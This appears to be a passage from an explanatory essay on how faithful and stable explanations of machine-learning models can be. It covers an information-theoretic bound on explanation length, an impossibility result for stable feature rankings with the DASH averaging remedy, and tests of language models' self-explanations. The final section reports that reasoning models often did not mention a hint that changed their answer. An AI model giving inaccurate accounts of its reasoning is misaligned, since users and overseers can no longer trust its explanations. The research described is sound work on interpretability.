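E[−log Q(y|x)] + E[L|eₓ| + 2 log(L|eₓ| + 1)] ≥ E[C(y|x)] + c

where E is the average over real inputs and their desired outputs. The terms are:

- −log Q(y|x), the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is small if the model gives the desired output a high probability.
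- |eₓ|, the number of characters in the explanation, and L, the largest number of bits needed for one character (7 for plain English text).
- C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the desired output from the input. Its average measures how complex the environment is.
- c, a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that produces the output:

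1. A completely faithful explanation lets a program calculate Q(y|x) for every output.
2. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, uses these probabilities to give each output a codeword of about −log Q(y|x) bits. Likely outputs get short codewords.
3. A fixed decoder can reconstruct y from x, the explanation and the codeword. The term 2 log(L|eₓ| + 1) covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.
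4. The decoder, explanation and codeword together form a program that produces y from x, so they cannot be shorter than C(y|x).

A model that performs well needs only short codewords, so in a complex environment most of the length has to come from the explanation. This holds only if a model can learn the complexity. If coin flips determine the outputs, the environment is complex, but the model's perplexity is also high, and a short explanation can state that all outputs are equally likely.

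### How long the explanation has to be

A program can always produce an answer by storing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer itself, and the inequality never requires the explanation for one input to be much longer than the desired output. If a model always gives the same reply to a question, a completely faithful explanation can consist of that reply and a statement that the model prints it. A person can read this as easily as the reply, but learns nothing from it. When a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, each output takes only one bit, so the inequality barely limits a separate explanation for each review.

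The inequality becomes much stronger if one explanation has to cover many inputs. We can treat 1,000 questions as a single input and their answers as a single output. Suppose the answers together need 10 million bits and the model's log perplexities add up to 2 million. Apart from the constant, a completely faithful explanation of the model then needs about 8 million bits, or more than a million characters. Suzuki and Wang emphasize that their result holds even for explanations of single inputs, but the required length grows like this because the explanation must be consistent across inputs.

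A model's code and parameters are already a completely faithful explanation of it. But Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading without stopping gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading a 7-billion-parameter model would take 14 years.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. But their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it leaves open whether a short text could get every probability right to within a thousandth. They acknowledge this, and also that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that language tasks are complex enough for the inequality to matter, and support this by pointing out that text generation did not work well until researchers built very large models.

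### One ranking for many models

A different conflict arises when an organization retrains its model. Suppose a hospital's data contain the same blood reading in two units, and it trains two dosing models with different random seeds. One model uses the first reading and the other uses the second, but they recommend the same doses. Caraker and colleagues ask whether a single ranking of the features could serve for both models. They define three properties:

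- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.

No ranking can have all three properties here. A complete ranking must put one reading above the other. If it is also stable, it gives the same order for both models, which is wrong for the model that relies on the readings in the opposite order. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which means that training can produce models that rank features in the same correlated group in opposite orders.

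Within a single model there is no such conflict, because ranking the features by that model's own importance scores is faithful and complete. These scores also aggregate over many cases, as the average absolute SHAP value does, so they no longer show differences between inputs. The result resembles the impossible trinity if we treat the random seed as the input, with stability corresponding to consistency and faithfulness to efficiency. But a doctor who uses only one model does not need an explanation that also fits the other models the hospital could have trained.

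Unstable feature rankings matter more when a lender has to give reasons for refusing a loan. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model whose main reason for a refusal could be income after one training run and debt-to-income ratio after another. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages their SHAP importance scores. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons change between runs. DASH ties interchangeable features, so the ranking is no longer complete. The average describes what training tends to produce, but the lender may use a model that relies on income alone. A tie between income and the debt ratio would then be stable but wrong about the model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept that explaining a group of models differs from explaining one of them, and they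 intend DASH to describe the group.

The claim that correlated features make the conflict inescapable for any standard training method is too strong. If the right dose depends only on feature A, and feature B is weakly correlated with A, then A will keep ranking first in models trained on plenty of data. The argument applies only to features that are nearly interchangeable.

The work is a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers. They checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that a particular dataset and training method have that property.

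### A language model as its own explanation

Any model, even a table of random outputs, is a consistent and efficient explanation of itself. Zhang and colleagues' ideal language model therefore avoids the conflict only if a person can read it.

Perfect training makes a completely faithful explanation longer. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, better performance lowers the perplexity, so the explanation has to account for more of the environment's complexity.

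More realistically, the user could read only what the model writes about itself. Such a text can be short and clear, but the model writes a new one for each question, and nothing guarantees that these texts agree with each other or with the model's behaviour. Even an honest model could give a mistaken account of how its outputs depend on its inputs.

Researchers can test such an account by changing the input and running the model again. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study from Anthropic, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

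*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested explanations that answer a what-if question directly. The researchers asked each language model to edit an input so that the model's own prediction would change, then checked its prediction for the edited input. The edits usually changed the prediction, but they were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little and the prediction stayed the same.

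Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. With the models in the second study, an applicant who asked for the smallest change that would get a loan approved could make that change and still be refused.
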